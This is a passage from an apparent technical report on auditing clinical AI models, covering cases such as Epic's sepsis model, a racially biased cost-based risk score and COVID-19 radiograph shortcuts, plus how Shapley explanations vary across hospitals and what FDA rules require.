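Wong and colleagues later ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same 227,091 hospital stays, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the second version did better at every one. The switch from logistic regression to trees may not explain the improvement, since Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and all four health systems had tuned the new model on their own past patients. Many organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study.

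The 2026 study also tests for the antibiotic problem in a way that any hospital could repeat with its own stored scores, if its vendor contract allows. Wong and colleagues recalculated accuracy using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. If a model mostly repeats what clinicians already suspect, its accuracy should fall sharply. The second version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, but the first version did not maintain its accuracy. Stored scores can therefore sometimes provide evidence of a fault's cause as well as its existence.

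The result of comparing scores with outcomes still depends on choices such as whether to count hospital stays or individual scores. At Emory Healthcare, 25% of the stays that the second version flagged involved sepsis. But each patient gets many scores during a stay, and only 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis. The 4% figure matters more to a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

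Each hospital also needs its own alert threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at the first two but not at the others. No attribution method would reveal this problem, because it comes from differences in how scores relate to sepsis among each hospital's patients.

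Wong and colleagues also compared the second version's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that accuracy followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They had the stored scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

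The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the score about equally accurate for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure of health that the developer had not trained the algorithm to predict. They estimated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

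An explanation method would probably not have revealed the problem. The algorithm did not take race as an input, so the interventional Shapley value for race would have been zero. The method would have attributed the scores to past illnesses and past spending, which both look like sensible reasons to offer someone more care. To notice the problem, a reader would have had to know that spending is a poor measure of need for some patients.

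The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower. It is harder to establish how many health systems changed the score they used. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists this algorithm and the Epic model among documented cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clear responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system. In both cases, academic researchers with access to hospital records published the evidence.

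### Outcomes that hide the fault

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, built on data covering 14,199 patients and 46 features, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Comparing predictions with deaths would not have exposed this problem, since tests on new patients would have confirmed the pattern for as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients that way. The prediction would have become wrong only once a hospital acted on it by treating these patients less aggressively.

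Researchers first noticed the problem in the 1990s, when they trained several kinds of model on these records. A neural network was the most accurate, but nobody could interpret it. A rule-learning system trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors on the project recognised that the rule reflected the treatment these patients received. The team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. The readable model of 2015 also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

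This case is the best argument for using explanations to find faults, but internal access was not strictly necessary. An auditor with query access could have changed "asthma" from yes to no in a sample of records and seen the predicted risk rise. It would have been practical to test all 46 features this way. A doctor would still have had to recognise from the results that the direction of the effect was dangerous. The readable model never became a product, and its main legacy is the explainable boosting machine.

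### Rebuilt COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported image models that could detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited this kind of model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers tended to publish instructions for making their models instead of the trained models. The auditors therefore built a representative network, varied it and tested hundreds of models on thousands of radiographs.

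They had full access to the models, but these were copies. As Cen and Alur point out, one training procedure can yield many models, so the audit is strong evidence about a common way of building COVID-19 detectors but weaker evidence about any particular detector.

The training data gave the auditors reason for suspicion. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) explains that the positive images in such datasets could all come from one source and the negative images from another. A network could then get almost every answer right without relying on signs of disease, by using any difference between the two sets of hospitals, such as the style of the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

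The auditors first tested the networks on images from other hospitals. The networks did well on new images from the sources they had trained on, but lost about half of their performance elsewhere. The auditors then trained networks on a second, single-region dataset that they expected to have fewer such differences. Those networks also did much worse on outside images.

These tests showed that the networks had learned something that did not carry over to new hospitals, but they did not identify what it was. Saliency maps suggested some possibilities, sometimes highlighting the lungs but also the side markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Joseph Janizek, one of the auditors, warned that a system might appear to behave well on a few radiographs, and that the problems became clear only when many were examined.

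The auditors made the maps with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, so they needed access to the classifiers' internals. Their later checks only required querying the classifiers, once per altered image. When they swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, the predictions changed. They also used generative networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the classifiers.

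The first test would have given a hospital enough evidence to reject these models. The explanations were more useful to developers, who needed to know what to fix. But a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. If two hospitals photograph their sickest patients lying in bed, a network that recognises the patient's position will do well at both, and only an explanation or an altered image will show why.

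*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined training data for shortcuts without testing any clinical model. The researchers trained detectors for particular cues, such as image sharpness or contrast, and checked whether each detector could separate positive from negative radiographs. An AUROC clearly different from 0.50 meant that the cue was available as a shortcut. They found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A developer can use this method before training a clinical model, but it doesn't show whether a given model exploits the available shortcuts.

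Few patients seem to have been at risk. The Allen School reports that multiple hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

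### Redrawn photographs of skin

A saliency map is not much help when a cue covers the whole image, as the colour of the lighting does. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes an audit, first published in 2023, that used redrawn images to look for such cues. The audit covered five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions.

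Some of the models were hard to obtain. The developers of several systems outside the audit declined to share their weights. A later version of ModelDerm had European approval, but its developers withheld the latest version because of their commercial plans, so the auditors used a public version from 2018. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps, and the auditors extracted the weights from the app files. A vendor can hardly prevent this when its model runs on a customer's phone, but it can by running the model on its own servers. The other two classifiers were DeepDerm, a published reproduction of a well-known academic model, and a smaller, retrained version of a competition winner.

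The auditors first compared the five classifiers' outputs with confirmed diagnoses. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that could not have been in any of their training data. These photographs included more varied skin tones and rarer conditions than the other test sets, so the result did not show which features had misled the classifiers.

The auditors trained generative networks to produce counterfactual explanations by redrawing each photograph in two ways, one that the classifier would score as benign and one that it would score as malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and stay close to the original. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar note in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that a user can construct counterfactuals with queries alone. This audit, however, used the classifiers'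 gradients to teach the generative networks which changes would move the score. The auditors had to rewrite part of ModelDerm's image processing because the original version did not give usable gradients. The audit needed ten generative networks, each of which took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

The auditors also had to make the technique more faithful to the classifier, because an earlier version could change features that the classifier ignored if they tended to occur with features that it used. Suppose a classifier relies on dark pigment, and dark lesions in the training photographs are often on hairy skin. The earlier technique might have added hair to the malignant version, and a dermatologist would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used hair. The auditors changed the generative network's training so that it no longer favored altering features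 the classifier ignored.

Two dermatologists then described how the images in each pair differed, without knowing which was the malignant version. They assessed 960 pairs, 192 for each of the five classifiers, each pair made from a different original photograph. At the stated rate of 20 pairs in half an hour, that is about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist.

The lesion was usually darker in the malignant versions, which is reassuring because dermatologists also associate darker lesions with malignancy. ModelDerm was an exception on dermoscopic images, which are taken with a magnifying instrument and which its developers had not used in training. For those pairs, its ranking of which image looked more malignant matched the dermatologists' ranking less often than expected by chance.

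The versions also differed in the skin around the lesion, and the classifiers often responded to these differences in opposite ways. Pinker skin was more common in the malignant versions for some classifiers and in the benign versions for others. Hair was usually associated with a benign score on dermoscopic images. For some classifiers, the surrounding skin was darker in the malignant versions, which could mean that these classifiers responded to skin tone or just to poor lighting. The auditors also tested brighter and darker images, but the results depended on how they altered the brightness, so this question remained open.

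The auditors confirmed the effect of colour by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again, which required only query access. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores and raised Scanoma's, consistent with the redrawn images. The largest average change for any colour was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, for DeepDerm. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result for a borderline lesion.

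The redrawn images were worth months of computing because they helped the auditors find possibilities nobody had listed in advance. The auditors had also tried saliency maps, including gradient-based ones and KernelSHAP, which took about an hour per image. DeGrave thinks such maps would have been unlikely to identify most of these features, because several overlap in the same part of the image or spread across all of it.

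Generative networks like these rarely change large shapes, so the audit could have missed a classifier that relied on the size of a lesion. Imrie and colleagues add that changing a feature could still affect the classifier's output even if a counterfactual leaves that feature unchanged. The two dermatologists generally agreed on the direction of each effect but not on how often it occurred.

Both apps were still free to download when DeGrave wrote the dissertation. Newer systems are more accurate. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) describes a study in which a recent model matched physicians with three to ten years of experience, although dermatologists with more than ten years did better than every AI system. Those results do not show whether lighting colour still affects the newer models.

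### Access and findings

| System | Auditors' access | What revealed the fault | What explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Stored scores and patient records | Missed sepsis cases and false alarms | The definition of sepsis and the list of predictors |
| Cost-based risk score | Stored scores, patient records and race | Different levels of illness at the same score | The choice of cost as the thing to predict |
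| Pneumonia model | Full | A readable rule, and later a readable model | Doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma |
| COVID-19 radiograph models | Full, to rebuilt copies | Poor results at other hospitals | Saliency maps, then altered images |
| Skin-cancer classifiers | Full | Poor results on new photographs | Redrawn images and dermatologists, then colour changes |

Comparing outputs with outcomes usually revealed a fault, and explanations mostly helped identify its cause. The pneumonia model is the clear exception, because treatment had changed the outcomes. The cost-based score is a partial exception, because its fault became visible only when researchers used a different outcome from the one the developer had chosen. Before relying on a recorded outcome, an auditor should therefore ask how the hospital's decisions affected it.

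The table cannot show how much explanation methods contribute to audits of hospital products. The auditors of the Epic model and the cost-based score worked from stored data, so their audits could not show what a gradient or a tree's splits would have added. The models that auditors could fully access were research models or phone apps. Access therefore varied with the type of product, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of the two.

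For language models, the closest equivalents are experiments such as Ahsan and Wallace's, which tested open models on discharge summaries rather than a product in use at a hospital. Auditing such a product by its outcomes would also be harder than auditing a sepsis score, which can be checked against the patient's record within days. A summary of a patient's notes has no recorded outcome, so someone has to compare it with the notes.

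Published audits also overstate how often auditors find faults. A study that exposes a serious problem in a famous product is easier to publish than one that finds nothing, and faults that every method missed go unreported. Wong and colleagues' check for differences between groups of patients is one of the few negative results here, and it appeared within a larger study. These cases therefore cannot show what share of clinical models are faulty, or how often a given method would miss a fault.

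## Using one explanation procedure across several hospitals

A hospital group or regulator that wants to check many sites in the same way can use a model-agnostic method, because the same code runs on any model. However, the attributions also depend on the reference data, how each hospital defines its inputs and the software's settings. Two hospitals can therefore follow the same procedure and get different explanations for the same patient and model.

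### One patient, two reference populations

In the earlier two-input model, the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure had a risk of 0.60. Against a healthy reference patient, the Shapley values were 0.35 for lactate and 0.20 for pressure. An intensive care unit might explain the same score against its own typical patient, who has high lactate and normal pressure. The model gives this reference patient a risk of 0.20. Both patients have high lactate, so swapping their lactate values doesn't change the risk, and lactate's Shapley value is 0. Low pressure raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60 whichever input is swapped first, so pressure's Shapley value is 0.40.

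Both explanations are correct. The first explains how this patient differs from a healthy one, and the second how the patient differs from a typical intensive-care patient. But a doctor who saw only the second might think the model ignores lactate, when a normal lactate would lower the patient's predicted risk to 0.05.

Real reference data contain a mixture of patients. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the Shapley values for a group of reference patients are the average of the values for each one. If the references are a mixture of the two kinds of patient above, the result depends only on their proportions:

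| Reference patients with high lactate | Base | Lactate | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as on a general ward | 0.065 | 0.315 | 0.22 |
| 60%, as in intensive care | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The ranking reverses once more than about 27% of the reference patients have high lactate.

Explanation methods with access to a model's internals still depend on the reference they compare each case with. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and *TriGuard* (2025) proposes a score for how much the method's maps change when the baseline is a blurred copy of the image instead of a black image. The version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts gives the same answer at every hospital that uses the same model file, but only because it compares every hospital's patients with the developer's.

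LIME has no single reference patient, but its library takes each feature's quartiles from the hospital's data, so a lactate of 3 mmol/L could be in the top quartile on a ward and the second quartile in intensive care. In one experiment, *VARSHAP* (2025) compared models trained on two datasets that differed only in one group of cases. SHAP's attributions for a point far from that group changed considerably, while LIME's were more consistent.

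The choice of reference data matters more when the data are unusual. *RelShap* considers the effect negligible if the reference data resemble the model's training data, but notes that heavily skewed data can distort SHAP explanations substantially. The overall ranking of variables seems fairly resilient. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) raised the share of patients with the rarer outcome in a clinical model's reference data from 8.8% to 50%. The order of the variables changed, but those at the top and bottom stayed largely the same.

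Explanations can also vary within one hospital if the software draws its reference patients at random. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which concerns radiotherapy for breast cancer, compared SHAP explanations based on different random sets of 30 reference cases. The average correlation between two feature rankings was 0.59, and two top-ten lists shared about six features. Larger samples reduce this variation. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), which used a database of intensive-care records, the variance of lactate's SHAP values fell by 87% when the number of reference patients rose from 100 to 1,000. Two hospitals with different patients would still get different explanations, but each would contain less noise.

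### Inputs that differ behind the same name

Hospitals also have to connect a model to their own records. Mass General Brigham, a US system that includes nine acute hospitals, tested the second Epic sepsis model without showing clinicians the scores. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the vendor specified the inputs and the hospital system mapped them to local equivalents. If another hospital mapped "oxygen delivery" to a different field in its nursing charts, its attribution for that input would have the same label as Mass General Brigham's but describe different data.

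Missing values cause a similar problem. Mass General Brigham treated a missing oxygen entry as room air and let the model handle all other gaps. A model that accepts missing values can learn from the absence of a lactate test. Its attribution for lactate may then partly reflect how often doctors order the test, which varies between hospitals.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a model that predicts deterioration in cardiac intensive care with an AUROC of 0.816. Twenty-nine of its inputs describe only how staff documented and managed the patient. These inputs alone gave an AUROC of 0.767, but removing them from the full model lowered its AUROC by only 0.007. Two models could therefore be almost equally accurate while one relied on charting habits and the other on physiology. The model that relied on charting habits would be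 riskier to move to a hospital with different habits.

When hospitals record different inputs, using only the ones they share may not make a single explanation procedure work for all of them. *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* describes a model based on repeated APACHE-II scores, which measure how ill an intensive-care patient is. The researchers could not test it on eICU, a multi-hospital database, because eICU lacked equivalent repeated measurements. They built a second model from the variables that both datasets had, but it performed poorly even on patients from the original institution. Explaining the second model would reveal little about the first. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) instead estimates Shapley values when some sites lack whole groups of features.

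A readable model makes differences between hospitals easier to find. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares what models learned about each feature from intensive-care patients in Dresden and from MIMIC-IV, a US database. Some features had consistent physiological effects in both places, while others reflected how one hospital collected its data. A hospital could make this comparison by plotting the curves from a vendor's model beside those from its own, without seeing the vendor's training data.

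### The same model at two hospitals

If two hospitals run identical copies of a model with the same level of access, any method that works at one will work at the other. They can compare the explanations directly if they also use the same reference patients, input definitions and settings.

The hospitals should first check that their copies of the model are identical. All four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues used the second Epic model under the same name, but each had adjusted it to its own patients, and Mass General Brigham had trained it on about 250,000 local hospital visits. A simple check is to run both copies on the same ten invented patients. Different scores would prove that the models or their input mappings differ, but matching scores would not prove that they are the same.

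In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the most thorough test of explanations across hospitals. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran both, unchanged, on new NIH images and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heat map, they divided the share that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered, so a map spread evenly over the image would score 1.

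The overall concentration of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps on the chest hardly changed between hospitals. But the maps were less concentrated for five of six individual findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The overall average hid this because each hospital had a different mix of findings. The transformer's maps became more concentrated at Stanford and changed in both directions in Hanoi, so a change in the maps does not by itself show that a model has become less reliable.

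Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a map concentrated on the chest was a sign that the network had correctly reported a finding. They compared this signal with the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the cut-off. The figures for the convolutional network are AUROCs for separating correct from false reports, where 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
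|---|---|---|---|
| Map concentrated on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Network's confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The maps were useless at the first two sites and somewhat informative at the third. In the formula that best fit the NIH data, which combined the map score with confidence measures, a concentrated map slightly raised the estimated chance of error. In Hanoi, errors were less likely when the map was concentrated, so adding the map score to the NIH formula made error detection worse there. Success at one hospital is therefore not enough reason for another to adopt a rule such as "distrust a prediction if the map points outside the chest."

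The network was the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the patients, the images or the labels. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers analyzed each finding separately, with a typical AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Much of the reversal is therefore explained by which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong. The labels may also have contributed, since software extracted the NIH labels from written reports while five radiologists agreed on those from Hanoi.

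Other studies report more stable results, mostly for overall rankings. In *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, the top predictor was how far patients could open their mouths, both in the original data and in 639 patients from two other Egyptian hospitals and private practices. Some lower-ranked features changed places. *FedEHR-Agents* (2026) reports that established predictors of death, such as kidney function, were important at three hospitals, although their SHAP values were distributed differently. But it compared only the top features that the hospitals had in common, which makes agreement likely. It attributes the different distributions to patients and local practice, but parts of the modelling were also specific to each hospital, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

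### Two vendors' models for the same task

A hospital choosing between two sepsis products can run KernelSHAP on both if it has query access. Model-specific methods may not be available for both, which Martin and colleagues identify as a limit on using them to compare different types of model.

Using SHAP for both products does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* applied SHAP to four types of model but calculated it in three ways: the exact tree method for boosted trees, a formula that assumes independent features for linear models, and a sampling approximation for the remaining type. Differences between such results may come from how SHAP was calculated as well as from the models.

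Two products may score patients on different scales. Dutta and colleagues note that an Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so a contribution of 10 points cannot be compared with a contribution of 0.10 from a product that outputs probabilities. The hospital could convert each score to a percentile among its own patients and have KernelSHAP explain the percentile. It would need to use the same patients and the same reference data for both products. If one product uses the latest lactate value and the other uses the change in lactate over six hours, the hospital should also change both inputs together whenever it changes a patient's lactate history.

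Similar feature rankings are only weak evidence that two models work the same way. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* found that ten algorithms for predicting poor pain relief after surgery had much the same important features. But the leading features were the average pain score, the scores at four and eight hours, and the trend in the scores, so almost any accurate model would have relied on early pain scores.

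Different rankings do not show that either explanation is wrong. If two models rely on different inputs, as in the earlier kidney example, faithful explanations of them should differ. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* argues that clinicians can trust an explanation only if it holds when the model changes. That is a reasonable test for learning about the disease, since a real cause should not depend on the choice of algorithm, but it is the wrong test for an auditor because it would reject those faithful explanations.

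### A model after an update

A query-based explanation method will normally still run after a vendor updates a model, but a model-specific one may not if the update changes the type of model, as when Epic switched from logistic regression to trees. To compare the explanations of the two versions fairly, auditors need to use the same patients, reference data, software and settings for both.

Suppose an update to the two-input model raises the risk for high lactate with normal pressure from 0.20 to 0.30 and changes nothing else. The example patient's score stays at 0.60. If the hospital also replaces its healthy reference patient with the intensive-care one, there are four possible explanations:

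| | Healthy reference patient | Intensive-care reference patient |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Lactate 0.35, pressure 0.20 | Lactate 0, pressure 0.40 |
| Updated model | Lactate 0.40, pressure 0.15 | Lactate 0, pressure 0.30 |

A hospital that compared only the top left and bottom right cells would see lactate's contribution vanish and might blame the update. The other two cells show that the change of reference patient caused the drop. With the healthy reference patient, the update slightly increased lactate's contribution.

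Random variation is a third possible cause. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes three sources of randomness: sampling combinations of features, choosing reference data and training the model. The hospital should therefore measure the variation between repeated runs of the old version before comparing it with the new one.

*Delta-Audit* (2025) compares versions with little computation. It runs occlusion on both versions with the same baseline and subtracts one set of scores from the other. With the healthy patient as the baseline, lactate scores 0.55 in both versions above, while pressure's score falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The old version must remain available, which is feasible at least for a while, since the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study kept calculating the first Epic model's scores in the background after they switched to the second.

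For images, even the choice between two similar methods can change the conclusion. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heat maps from an early and a late stage of training for three chest-radiograph networks. They used only images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages, so corrected errors could not explain a change in the maps. They then measured the overlap between the highlighted areas, where 1 means identical:

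| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Both methods are variants of Grad-CAM, but the network with the most stable explanations differed between them. ResNet50V2 had the least stable explanations under both. Most of each network was frozen during the first training stage, so the two stages differed more than two releases of a product might. Still, a vendor's claim that its explanations stayed stable after an update means little unless the vendor names the explanation method.

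If a hospital keeps using an old explanation after updating its model, that explanation may be less faithful to the new model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested this by disturbing the five features that an old model's explanation ranked highest and measuring how much the current model's score changed. The change was about three-quarters as large as when the current model's own top five features were disturbed. This gap was present from the start and stayed roughly constant over four periods.

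### A model that runs only inside the records system

If the records system scores only real patients, the hospital is limited to cohort Shapley or a surrogate model fitted to its stored scores. These results are the hardest to compare between sites because they depend on which patients each hospital treated. At a minimum, the hospitals need to use the same period, input definitions and rule for deciding which patients are similar, such as lactate within 0.5 mmol/L.

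Epic's model scores patients every 15 minutes, so a hospital could also look for consecutive scores between which a new lactate result arrived and little else changed. The difference between the two scores would approximate the result of querying the model with only the lactate value changed. It would be less reliable than a real query, because other inputs may have changed too and doctors order lactate tests when they are already worried about a patient.

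If the vendor runs the model in a test copy of the records system, the hospital could query it by entering invented patients. Occlusion needs 41 records for 40 inputs, which the system could score in a single 15-minute cycle, but KernelSHAP's 212,800 evaluations would take about 22 days at 100 records per cycle. The invented patients would also need realistic histories. For example, Epic advises against using its second model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count.

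Some records systems restrict what outside software can write. Boulanger found that a standard version of OpenEMR, an open-source records system, did not let outside programs write clinical data through FHIR, the usual exchange standard, so he used an interface that works only with OpenEMR. An audit tool that depends on such a workaround would need a new one for each vendor's system.

### Contracts, computing, privacy and staff

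A hospital's right to query a model repeatedly depends partly on its contract with the vendor. Vendors have a commercial reason to limit queries, since someone with hundreds of thousands of inputs and outputs could train a close copy of the model. A hospital should therefore agree on a number of audit queries before it buys the product, when it has the most bargaining power. Vendor transparency is already a concern for the industry. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) comes from HSCC, a US health-sector group that set up a task force on the risks of AI bought from other companies.

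If the vendor refuses to allow enough queries, it could run an agreed procedure on its own servers and return the attributions. This protects the model but requires the hospital to trust the vendor's work. The hospital could check some of that work by sending records of invented patients and making a few direct queries.

The computation required limits how many reference patients a hospital can use. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* describes this number as the setting that most affects both running time and performance. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 would raise the number of model evaluations KernelSHAP needs for one patient to more than two million.

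Reference data also raise privacy problems. KernelSHAP's altered records combine real values from two patients, so sending them to a vendor's server discloses patient data. Hospitals that want to use the same references would also have to share records. They could avoid both problems and reduce computation by agreeing on an invented reference patient with normal values, although this patient would not represent any hospital's population.

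Hospitals can also combine explanations without sharing patient records. Suppose several hospitals run the same model, and each explains the model's prediction for the same invented patient using its own reference patients. Because Shapley values average over reference patients, the mean of the hospitals' attributions, weighted by the number of reference patients at each, equals the result from one pooled dataset. Wong and colleagues took a similar approach, measuring accuracy separately at each site without exchanging patient data.

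Someone has to do this work after every update. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that nearly all health systems now review AI tools before launch, but it is much less clear who checks them 18 months later. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that even the Mayo Clinic spends far more on maintaining clinical AI than its chief AI officer expected. A small hospital without data scientists is unlikely to choose reference data or measure sampling noise by itself. It could share an audit team with other hospitals or use a simpler model. Bohlen and colleagues found that models of low and medium complexity transferred better between Dresden and the US database and needed less local data.

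### A record for repeating an explanation

An explanation is repeatable if someone else can produce the same numbers from a written record. For one KernelSHAP explanation, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, adjusted on local patients from 2023, installed on 4 March 2026 |
| Output explained | Probability after local recalibration |
| Patient's inputs | Values used at 14:15, with units and missing entries |
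| Reference data | 100 ward patients chosen at random from January to June 2026, with a stored list |
| Method version | KernelSHAP in SHAP 0.52.0 |
| Settings | 2,128 feature combinations, automatic feature selection off |
| Random seed and noise | Seed 42; largest standard deviation over ten other seeds, 0.01 |
| Faithfulness check | Resetting the top three inputs lowered the score by 0.31; resetting three random inputs lowered it by 0.04 |

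Some researchers already report parts of this. *A Risk-Oriented and Explainable Hierarchical AI Framework for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, for example, names the tree method and version 0.51.0 of the SHAP library. The version matters because defaults change, as they did when version 0.47.0 introduced automatic feature selection.

The output needs its own entry because hospitals often recalibrate a model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match local outcomes. The vendor's explanation may describe the unadjusted score, while the doctor sees the adjusted one.

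A seed alone does not show how much the random draw affected the explanation. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends reporting the variance of SHAP values for individual patients, along with the computing resources and time they required. An auditor could use the variance to see that a difference of 0.01 between two hospitals is probably noise, while one of 0.10 is probably not.

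The faithfulness check in the table follows *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, which compared the effects of changing top-ranked features and changing random or bottom-ranked ones. The check needs only a few extra queries. A hospital with only stored scores cannot run it and should record that the explanation's faithfulness is untested.

The reference patients are the hardest item to preserve. A list of record numbers is useless if the hospital later corrects or deletes those records, so the hospital needs to keep a secure copy of the values the software used. An outside auditor may not be allowed to see that copy. The hospital can therefore add a second explanation to the record, one that compares an invented patient with an invented reference patient. Anyone with query access to the same version of the model can repeat it.

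## What regulators ask for and what auditors may see

A hospital needs the vendor's cooperation to keep a record like the one above, and it can demand only what its contract or the law requires. US and EU rules mostly require developers to document their models. Some come close to requiring an explanation of individual outputs, but none prescribes SHAP, Grad-CAM or any other kind of method. Regulators and the bodies that certify products can sometimes inspect a model's internals, but these rules don't give hospitals that right.

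### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as radiographs or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
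3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The fourth criterion is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation of individual outputs. But it is only a condition for the exemption, and a developer whose software does not meet it can still seek FDA authorisation.

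Software that analyses radiographs fails the first criterion for the exemption, so it is a device however good its heat maps or other explanations are.

A SHAP plot for a risk score is a harder case, because it supplies only part of what the guidance recommends. The guidance recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the inputs, the logic of the method in plain language, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. For the patient whose score of 40 included 15 points for lactate and 12 for breathing rate, a doctor can check that the lactate was high, but not whether a high lactate should add 15 points. The plot would probably fail alone, though it might pass as one part of a fuller account. A readable model has a better chance, because the doctor can compare its lactate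 curve with published evidence.

Reviewing the basis for a recommendation also takes time, which a nurse responding to a sepsis alert may not have. The 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. More products may now depend on the fourth criterion for their exemption.

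The guidance includes no test of faithfulness. A vendor could satisfy a reviewer with an explanation that doctors find clear and sensible, even if it misrepresents the model.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit. It recommends describing the model, its training and test data, its performance in different groups of patients and the plan for monitoring it. It also includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of these facts. Under separate guidance from December 2024, a developer can get advance approval for specified changes to a model. Such a change could alter the explanations doctors see without requiring a new FDA review. Neither document gives a hospital the right to query or inspect the model.

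### The 31 source attributes

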